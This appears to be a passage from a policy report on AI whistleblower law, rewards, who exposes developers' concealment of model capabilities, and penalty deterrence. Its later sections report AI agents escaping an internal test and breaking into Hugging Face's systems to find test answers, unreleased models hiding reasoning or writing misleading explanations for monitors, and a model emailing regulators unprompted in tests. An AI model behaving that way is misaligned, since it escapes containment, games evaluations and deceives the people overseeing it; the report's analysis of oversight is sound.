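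Adding a reward to SB 53 would change little unless its penalties also rose. A 30% share of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a year. A 10% share of the largest AI Act fine in the table would be €60 million.

### Evidence and objections

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, claims in his office's *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026) that the False Claims Act has recovered about $85 billion since he strengthened it in 1986. That total includes cases the government started itself, and it does not show how many whistleblowers would have come forward without a reward. But most of the money recovered recently has come from qui tam suits, which brought in more than $2.4 billion of about $2.9 billion in the 2024 financial year, according to the Justice Department.

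The economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied whether whistleblower cases deter fraud in Medicare, the public health insurance programme. He examined several cases that had recovered about $1.9 billion and compared later spending on the treatments involved with spending on similar ones. He estimated that the cases had saved roughly $19 billion by discouraging further overbilling. But Medicare keeps a record of every bill, so fraud there is much easier to measure than an AI developer's choice of test.

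Rewards may attract weak tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 people. False tips earn nothing, and people who apply for an award must declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true. But somebody still has to read the tips, and few officials can judge whether a gap between two AI test scores is suspicious.

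Delay is a more serious worry when a model is dangerous. An employee might wait for the fraud to grow, because larger sanctions mean a larger award. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and under the False Claims Act a second person generally cannot sue over the same fraud, which encourages prompt reporting. Rewards might also tempt employees to bypass the company's own reporting channels. The SEC partly offsets this by treating employees who report internally and then to the SEC within 120 days as if they had reported to it on the earlier date.

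Critics also dislike **reporting for profit**, and a developer's lawyers can tell a jury that the main witness stands to gain millions. That matters less when a test log supports her account. Many employees would give up more in salary and shares by reporting than they could expect from an award, which may take years or never come.

Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge. In *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2024), a federal judge in Florida held that Congress could not let private people sue on the government's behalf in this way, although appeals courts had previously upheld such suits.

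### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to protect people who report problems at AI companies. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*.

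The Senate version, S. 1792, is reproduced in U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
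- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Under the proposed federal law, whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press.

Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they acted in good faith. The bill's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, so an engineer who sincerely but carelessly misread a test log might not qualify.

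The bill is broader than SB 53. It covers more than the staff responsible for catastrophic risk, clearly includes contractors, and does not require a danger to more than 50 people. For example, it could protect an engineer in any state who reported that a model was able to disable one hospital's computers.

Under the proposed federal law, an employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into arbitration first. The burden of proof would be the same as under California law and Sarbanes-Oxley.

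The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, and is out of work for 18 months would lose about $418,000 in salary and the same amount in shares. If a court doubled only the salary, she would receive about $836,000, which would cover her loss but not compensate her for the extra risk she took. If it also doubled the shares, she would receive about $1.67 million. An award based only on salary could leave employees much worse off if they lose large grants of unvested shares that have risen in value. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy that excludes equity might cover only 20–30% of the real harm.

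**Deadlines.** The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But an employee must first complain to the Labor Department and wait up to 180 days for its decision before suing, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The bill adopts the department's procedure for aviation workers, who have 90 days to complain. Unless Congress clarifies whether that deadline applies, an employee who waits a year to complain could lose her case despite the six-year limit.

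The right to move to court after 180 days is still valuable. Wilson and colleagues note that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint from John Barnett, who had reported safety problems at Boeing.

### The "appropriately respond" wording

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees does. They think that under the current wording a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that an employer could use any response as a defence, however superficial. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to do so.

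The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects a report of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But the wording creates a timing problem. If an engineer discovers on Monday that a model can help someone make a biological weapon and tells a federal agency on Tuesday, the company has hardly had time to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond adequately.

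The wording leaves an employee's early report to an agency unprotected. A supporter could argue that companies deserve a chance to fix a danger before an employee goes to the government, but this is a weak reason to withhold protection, even if it is a reason to encourage internal reports.

This dispute would not matter in many concealment cases, because an employee who reported that her company had lied to investors or a federal agency would be reporting a violation of federal law. It would matter if the false statement seemed to break only SB 53. The federal bill does not cover violations of state law, so she would have to base her claim to protection on the danger itself.

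### Outside evaluators

The bill forbids retaliation by an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays the covered person for work. It would therefore protect an independent contractor whom a developer pays directly. It would usually protect an engineer employed by a separate testing organisation only against retaliation by that organisation, because the developer does not pay her. Some organisations test models under partnerships without any payment from the developer.

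As Gitau and colleagues point out, such evaluators may see evidence that a developer reported results selectively or set up a test so that it would predictably understate the model's capabilities. If an evaluator reported this, the developer could respond by ending the organisation's access to its models. Under the bill, neither the engineer nor her employer would clearly have a claim against the developer.

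The proposal would protect any person, including an organisation, that has access under a written agreement to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. The ban on retaliation would also apply to any company whose contract lets it influence that person's work, whether or not it pays them. Congress already protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, even though the government does not employ them.

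The proposal would still let a developer stop working with an evaluator for ordinary reasons, such as poor work, but the developer might have to prove those reasons in court if the evaluator had recently reported it.

### The amendments of July 2026

Gitau and colleagues published their proposals on 15 July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Besides covering state law and outside evaluators, they would change the bill in these ways:

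- **Equity:** back pay would expressly include shares and similar rights.
- **Visas:** withdrawing a worker's visa petition because of a report would count as retaliation. A worker with a credible case could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.
- **Secrecy agreements:** employers could not use agreements that discourage protected reports, even if they never enforced them. The model is Rule 21F-17.
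- **Timing:** a court would presume retaliation if the employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California law already does.
- **Refusal and assistance:** the bill would protect people who refuse an apparently unlawful order or help a colleague to report.
- **Penalties:** a company could pay up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. Individuals who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or five years if the report concerned a substantial danger to the public.

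For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 1% is $200 million, while California's civil penalty for retaliating against an employee is $10,000. The larger figure would be hard for a company to ignore, but it might also make the bill harder to pass.

The most controversial proposal may be to protect disclosures to the public, under conditions much like those in the EU Whistleblower Directive. Classified information would stay excluded. A year earlier, Ganz and Koch had co-written the paper by Wilson and colleagues, which recommended letting whistleblowers give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public. Public disclosure could alert people who would stay in danger if an agency acted slowly. It could also reveal how to misuse a model, and the proposal has no specific exception for unclassified details of that kind.

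### Progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

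That route soon became harder. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government. POGO noted that negotiators might work from the committee's text without a full Senate debate, leaving fewer chances to add amendments.

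In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending.

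The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has its own whistleblower protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsors split the package into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, said they might recombine the bills for a vote in December.

Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and that much of the argument over its technology provisions concerned exports of AI chips to China. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was not yet law. If Congress does not pass it, alone or as part of another bill, before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

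## Whether insiders are the likeliest to expose concealment

Supporters of stronger whistleblower laws often assume that employees are most likely to reveal that a developer has understated what its model can do. This is plausible because concealment means reporting a result that differs from the internal one, and often only employees can see both. An engineer who measured 55% can see that the published report says 30%, whereas an outside tester who gets 55% learns that the model is more capable than reported, but not that the developer knew.

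Several other groups could also expose concealment:

- **Outside testers** can measure the model's ability directly, if they get the real model and enough time.
- **Auditors** can compare test records with the published report, but they depend on the developer for the records.
- **Regulators** can demand documents, though they usually need a reason to suspect a particular report.
- **Journalists** can combine accounts from several people and publish them long before a court would rule. Many of their sources are insiders.
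- **Victims** of an incident may learn what a model can do from the damage it does to them.

There are too few known cases of capability concealment to study, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of corporate wrongdoing.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

In the best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from investors' class actions and removed weak ones, such as those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. For each case they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light.

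In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
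| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, law firms and shareholders | 17 | 11% | 8% |

Employees were the largest group but revealed only about one in six of these frauds. That figure is probably too low. Dyck and colleagues credited the media when an article gave no source, so some of those journalists may have had a secret tip from an employee. They also credited whoever revealed a fraud first, which for Enron was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not Sherron Watkins, the executive usually known as the Enron whistleblower.

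Money made a large difference. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Employees who could expose capability concealment are more like those in the other industries, because neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act pays rewards.

Auditors revealed 6% of frauds before the accounting reforms that followed the Enron scandal and 24% afterwards, which suggests that a clearer legal duty can make auditors more useful in exposing fraud. But half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% at companies where someone else revealed it. Auditors of AI developers in Illinois may face the same pressure to stay silent, because the developer will choose and pay them.

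*Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories, reported by the members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners who investigated them. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips probably revealed about a quarter of all cases. Internal audit, the next most common method, revealed 15%.

These figures are a poor guide to capability concealment. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated, and fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses were usable. More importantly, the survey covers people who misuse their employer's money or property. Reporting a colleague's theft helps the company, but exposing a false report about a model's capabilities may delay the company's main product and reduce the value of everyone's shares.

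The closest category in the survey is probably financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately falsifies the organisation's accounts. It made up only 6% of cases and typically lasted 24 months before discovery, twice as long as frauds overall. ACFE also found that frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. A false report approved by senior managers might also take longer to detect.

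### Thirty known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a group in Washington, DC. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. The two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a California power company.

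Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside. If employees of AI developers behave similarly, many developers will receive a warning before any authority does, which gives a dishonest manager time to destroy evidence.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because Beri and Baker could not establish what happened in every case. The most common forms were harassment and unjust dismissal, and reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% of them. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of employees who revealed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

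### Why known whistleblowers are a misleading sample

A list of known whistleblowers cannot show how often insiders expose wrongdoing, because it leaves out the insiders who stayed silent. It also leaves out most outsiders who discover wrongdoing through their work, since people rarely call regulators or academic researchers whistleblowers.

Suppose that 100 developers conceal a capability, with these invented results:

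| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| An employee exposed it | 9 |
| An outsider exposed it and became known as a whistleblower | 1 |
| Testers, regulators, journalists or victims exposed it | 20 |
| Nobody exposed it | 70 |

Insiders would make up 90% of a list of ten whistleblowers, but they would have exposed only 30% of the cases that came to light and 9% of all cases.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only successful whistleblowers and over-represents famous ones. They collected some information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish. They also cite the SEC's reward programme, where 62% of whistleblowers were insiders. That share is well below 90%, and the programme invites tips from outsiders.

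The retaliation figure has a similar problem. The true rate may be lower, because an employee whose manager thanks her and corrects the report is unlikely to become famous. But people who expected severe retaliation may have said nothing, which would make the danger look smaller than it was.

The studies of fraud avoid part of this problem because they start from frauds and identify who revealed them. But they cover only frauds that someone discovered. If one kind of concealment is almost never discovered, studies of this type can't show who could have exposed it.

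### Volkswagen

Outside testers exposed the best-known case of a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use the results to press for stricter rules in Europe.

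The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and the other at 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road as well.

Volkswagen's software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect official tests, and turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected one. The researchers published their results in May 2014 but could not tell why the figures differed. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then spent more than a year asking the company for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but new tests showed emissions were still too high.

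In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee helped to end the dispute by telling the California regulator, against supervisors' instructions, that some cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. The company admitted the deception two weeks later, after the regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models. The EPA made it public on 18 September.

Other employees had known for years. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement that engineers objected to the software in 2006 and that a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. Once the company expected an investigation, about 40 employees destroyed documents.

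In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three US crimes, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, in addition to compensating owners. A US court sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had lied to regulators, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers. It sentenced two to prison, one for four and a half years and one for two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences.

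### Theranos

Theranos, a private company in California, claimed that it could run more than 200 medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Its own device, the Edison, could perform only about a dozen, and it often performed those inaccurately. The company ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. It overstated what its technology could do and also kept its real test results from the public.

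Two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, saw the Edison fail quality checks. Shultz asked New York's health department about the company's practices under a false name, then wrote to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes. In April 2014, he resigned after her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent him an insulting reply, and Cheung resigned after complaining to Balwani. The public did not learn of the problems for another 18 months.

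The investigation that exposed Theranos began with an outsider, a pathologist and blogger who doubted the company's claims and contacted John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou then found the former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, who described what was happening inside the company. Cheung and Shultz also became sources, despite pressure from the company's lawyers. Shultz's parents reportedly spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

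In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and the *Journal* published its first article the next month. The agency's inspectors found problems serious enough to endanger patients, and Theranos later cancelled two years of Edison results. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud, and a judge sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13.

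### Why different people exposed the two companies

Anyone could rent or buy a Volkswagen and measure its emissions, whereas very few people outside Theranos could examine its Edison blood-testing machine. Patients could compare their results with another laboratory's, but one odd result proves little, and only employees could see the failures across many samples.

A released AI model is more like the Volkswagen, because millions of people can use it and some will try things the developer reported it couldn't do. With an unreleased model, as with the Edison, outsiders usually see only what the developer chooses to show them.

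Both cases relied on outsiders and insiders. Outside testers found Volkswagen's excess emissions, and an insider helped explain them. Insiders confirmed an outsider's suspicions about Theranos. Similarly, an outside test could reveal that an AI model was more capable than reported, and an employee or a subpoenaed record could then establish that the developer had known.

### How facts about AI developers emerged in 2026

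Hugging Face, the victim of the year's most prominent AI incident, was the first to disclose it. Arnold and Llerena recount that on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, including one it had not released. Hugging Face could describe the attack, but the public learned from OpenAI that the agents had escaped from an internal test and were looking for the test's answers.

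The attack revealed a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, but this does not show that OpenAI had concealed it. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they escaped. No public evidence suggests that it had already measured this ability and understated it. If it had, Hugging Face's security records would have been valuable evidence of what the models could do, but not of what OpenAI knew beforehand.

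Other facts came out in different ways. Anthropic itself disclosed its models' attacks, and the press reported a breach involving Gemini before Google confirmed it. California says its investigators obtained OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents. Of these disclosures, only OpenAI's admission comes close to concealed capability, as the breaches mainly concerned security.

Insiders became more prominent in November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared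 that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and pointed out that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Mills did not report that either company had given a regulator a false test result. A company can have a more powerful model than the one it sells without misleading anyone, and both companies had publicised some of what their unreleased models could do. The article noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, and that OpenAI had used another to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

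Nor are the models' misleading explanations, by themselves, capability concealment by a developer.

The article still shows that insiders can draw attention to facts that are hard to learn from outside. According to IBTimes UK, Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. But the sources were anonymous, and Mills did not say how many were current employees. A regulator would need to find a witness or a document before using their claims in a case.

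None of the events of 2026 is a confirmed case of capability concealment, so they cannot establish who is most likely to expose it. They do show that victims and investigators can reveal serious problems before any employee does so publicly.

### When insiders are the likeliest route

Who is likeliest to expose concealment depends mainly on how the developer did it and whether outsiders can use the model.

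| How the developer concealed the capability | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| It left out a high test score | An employee | An employee for the missing score; users may find the ability itself |
| It gave outside testers a weaker version | An employee, or a tester who notices something odd | A tester who compares that version with the released one |
| It presented weak testing as thorough | An employee, or a regulator that examines the methods | Outside testers and users |
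| It published accurate figures with a false conclusion | A regulator or auditor who reads the full report | Any expert who checks the figures |

Insiders are therefore the people most likely to expose concealment when the model is unreleased and the missing evidence exists only in the company's files. They are also likely to be the best source on whether a false report was deliberate, even if an outsider discovers that it is false.

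Insiders matter less once the public can use the model, particularly if users can come across the hidden ability in ordinary work. A programmer may notice by accident that a model can find software vulnerabilities. But few users will discover that it can help make a biological weapon, because ordinary people do not ask for such help and the developer's safeguards should block those who do. Employees may remain the people most likely to expose that kind of ability long after release.

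The European Commission's powers to demand records and test models could also make insiders less important. But the Commission has to know what to look for, and it may learn that from an employee's tip. Random inspections would reduce its dependence on tips.

### Smaller teams, secrecy and AI agents

The chance that someone speaks up depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about a false report has a 2% chance of reporting it to an authority within a year, and decides independently of the others. If n people know, the chance of at least one report is:

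1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each person who knows about the concealment independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64% with 50 people and about 8% with four. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why a company could reduce its risk of exposure by telling fewer people.

Loyalty would make each employee less likely to report concealment. If each person's chance of reporting fell from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report from a group of 50 would drop from 64% to about 22%. Employees may believe in the company's mission, own valuable shares or fear losing their friends. Beri and Baker found that social pressure had discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in their sample, and they describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit. People in a close group also influence one another, so 50 loyal colleagues may all stay silent for the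 same reason.

Loyalty can also encourage employees to expose concealment if they feel it towards the public or the company's stated commitment to safety. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive. A developer that recruits people because they worry about dangerous AI may find them harder to silence than ordinary employees. Some unhappy employees will leave instead of speaking out, though. Dyck and colleagues concluded from the Enron case that changing jobs quickly and quietly was the best way to protect one's reputation.

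**Compartmentalisation** means dividing information so that each person sees only part of it. If the team that ran a test and the team that wrote the report each knew only its own part, nobody outside management could recognise the report as false. This could seriously hinder whistleblowing, because at least 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample of 30 knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing.

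Publishing the report partly solves this problem. If the 30% figure appears in a public system card, every engineer who saw the 55% score can notice the difference, whereas perhaps only a handful of people can if it appears only in a confidential report to a regulator. Confidential reports do protect dangerous details, and a developer could limit the loss of potential witnesses by letting the team that ran the tests read and approve the final report.

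Companies have legitimate reasons to compartmentalise their work, including security and protecting trade secrets. An investigator should therefore not treat restricted access as evidence of concealment without other signs, such as a manager restricting access to a result just after it crossed a threshold.

AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses much further. Suppose agents run the tests, compare the results and draft the report for one manager to approve. If that manager tells them to omit the highest score, other people may never learn that it existed. An agent also has no legal right to report wrongdoing and would be an unusual witness.

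A dishonest developer's own AI agents might still alert someone, but it would be unwise to rely on them. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. But those tests were artificial, and a developer controls its agents' training, instructions and access to email.

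AI agents may leave better records than people, because software can save every instruction and test result automatically. In a company with few human witnesses, those logs could become the main evidence if the developer must keep them and cannot alter them unnoticed. Someone outside the company would also need the power to inspect the logs without waiting for a tip.

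## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

Concealing a capability is a gamble for a developer, which gains if nobody finds out and loses if somebody does. The standard model of such choices comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. He expressed the value of an offence to the offender as:

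p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and p is the probability of punishment. U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a company that simply wants the best average financial result, concealment pays when:

G > p × F

G is the gain from concealment, F is the cost of the sanction, and p is the probability that somebody discovers the concealment, an authority brings a case, and the case succeeds.

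Becker showed that an offender's attitude to risk determines whether a more likely punishment deters better than a larger one. A risk-averse offender responds more to a 10% increase in the size of the punishment than to a 10% increase in its probability. An offender who enjoys risk responds more to the increase in probability, and one who is indifferent to risk responds equally to both.

### A developer with $20 billion in revenue

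Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, or about $1.67 billion a month. Its tests reveal a dangerous capability, and reporting it would delay a new model by a month. The delay would cost the developer 10% of that month's revenue, about $167 million.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 could not deter this developer. Even if the penalty were certain, the developer would be about $166 million better off. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would not have deterred it either.

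The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. It deters the developer only if the chance of paying it exceeds 167/600, or about 28%. The answer changes quickly with the size of the gain:

| What the developer avoids | Gain | Chance of a $600 million fine needed to deter | Number of certain $1 million penalties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 10% of revenue for half a month | $83 million | 14% | 84 |
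| Losing 10% of revenue for one month | $167 million | 28% | 167 |
| Losing 10% of revenue for three months | $500 million | 83% | 500 |
| Losing 40% of revenue for one month | $667 million | Not enough even if certain | 667 |

These figures treat all the extra revenue as profit. If half of it went on computing and other costs, the one-month gain would be $83 million. The gain would also be smaller if customers waited a month and then bought the model. It could be much larger if they signed long contracts with a competitor during the delay.

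The number of violations matters most under laws with small penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that found 67,000 misleading communications could impose slightly more than the $167 million gain. If the chance of losing the case were 25%, the court would have to find about 267,000 for the expected penalty to match the gain. A count that high is conceivable, since California courts counted more than 240,000 violations in the Johnson & Johnson case.

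A regulator may also impose much less than the maximum. The European Commission's merger fines on Facebook and General Electric were about 40% and 5% of the legal limit. At 40% of the AI Act's limit, the developer would pay $240 million, and the chance of a sanction would have to exceed 69% to deter it. At 5%, it would pay $30 million, which would not deter it even if a sanction were certain.

Delay weakens the threat further. If the developer expected to pay the $600 million in five years and discounted future money at 10% a year, the fine would be worth about $373 million today. The chance of a sanction would then have to be about 45% to deter concealment. Fast growth could offset this, because the maximum fine rises with turnover.

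A 28% chance of detection is slightly below the estimated rate for corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies came under extra scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to come to light. The evidence suggests that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

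If the same were true of capability concealment, more than 83% of detected cases would have to end in the maximum fine to deter the developer. That is unlikely. The comparison is rough, though, because securities fraud leaves financial records that accountants know how to check, whereas a released AI model has millions of users who might discover what it can do.

### How a witness changes the probability

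An employee who reports concealment can make a sanction much more likely by telling the authority which test log to request. Suppose the chance of a sanction is 10% if no employee reports the concealment and 60% if one does. As before, each employee who knows about it has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. All these probabilities are invented.

| Employees who know | Chance that at least one reports | Overall chance of a sanction | Expected cost of a $600 million fine |
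|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 14% | $83 million |
| 22 | 36% | 28% | $168 million |
| 50 | 64% | 42% | $251 million |

With these figures, concealment is no longer profitable once about 22 people know. A $1 million penalty would still have an expected cost of less than $500,000 with 50 potential witnesses. Better whistleblower protection therefore does little to make SB 53's penalty a deterrent, although a witness who comes forward could also help other authorities impose larger penalties.

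In this model, a developer also has a financial reason to punish someone who speaks up. If fear after one employee's dismissal made each of the other 49, and the replacement, half as likely to report the next concealment, the expected fine for that concealment would fall from $251 million to about $178 million. The developer would save about $72 million, while California's civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000.

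Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine for retaliation that would be $200 million for this developer. The expected fine would exceed the $72 million saving if the chance of paying the maximum were above 36%.

### Costs other than fines

A fine may be only a small part of what a developer loses when its deception comes to light.

Market restrictions can take away the benefit of launching early. A developer that concealed a capability to avoid a one-month delay could have its model kept off the market for longer than that. If a regulator made the developer withdraw the model for three months, and the model brought in 10% of its revenue, the developer would lose $500 million in revenue.

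Injunctions can force a company to change how it tests models, accept outside monitors or stop certain work. Their cost is hard to predict, so they may worry a cautious board more than a fine with a known maximum. California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI.

**Disgorgement** makes a company give up what it gained from breaking the law. It is a weak deterrent by itself, because a developer that must return $167 million if caught, but keeps it otherwise, still profits on average. It works better combined with a fine. A $600 million fine alone would deter the developer only if the chance of being sanctioned were at least 28%, and adding disgorgement would lower that threshold to about 22%.

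Losing contracts could matter a great deal to a developer that sells to governments. US agencies can bar a dishonest company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. But an agency that depends on one of a few advanced models may be reluctant to bar its developer.

A company that lied about a dangerous model could also lose staff, since experienced researchers in the industry can easily find another job. Some employees might instead accept management's explanation or stay until their shares vest. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of departures in advance.

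**Falls in the share price** can be many times larger than the fine, but their size depends on who the misconduct harmed. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* summarises research by Armour, Mayer and Polo on companies that British financial regulators penalised between 2001 and 2011. The regulators made only one announcement per case, at the end, which included the fine and any compensation. The researchers could therefore measure how much each share price moved in the three days around the announcement and subtract what the company had to pay.

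On average, a company's value fell by nine times the financial penalty. But only companies that had harmed customers or investors suffered this loss of reputation. Announcing a fine for harming people who did not trade with the company had no effect on its share price, apparently because customers saw no reason to stop dealing with a company that had mistreated somebody else.

Deterring capability concealment is a serious problem when the hidden capability mainly endangers third parties. If a developer hides that its model can help make a biological weapon, customers who use the model to write software may not care, because the danger is mostly to other people. Investors may react more strongly to a hidden ability to break out of restrictions, because it threatens the customers' own systems. The researchers conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties,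 because developers will not face additional market losses for it.

The nine-to-one ratio comes from financial misconduct cases in one country, so multiplying a $600 million AI fine by nine would be wrong. Investors in an AI developer may also react to the prospect of new restrictions, even if customers stay.

### Personal liability

When an executive approves a false report, the company gains $167 million, but she might gain only a $2 million bonus for launching on time. Suppose she faces a 5% chance of a prison sentence that she would pay $50 million to avoid. Her expected loss is $2.5 million, which is more than the bonus, so she has a reason to refuse even if the company would profit. Deterring an individual can therefore take a much smaller chance of punishment than deterring a company.

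Prison is also harder to pass on to someone else. A company can often pay an executive's legal costs and sometimes a settlement, but she has to serve a prison sentence herself. Becker noted that a prison term of a given length generally costs more to people who could earn more outside, and senior staff at AI companies have high earnings to lose.

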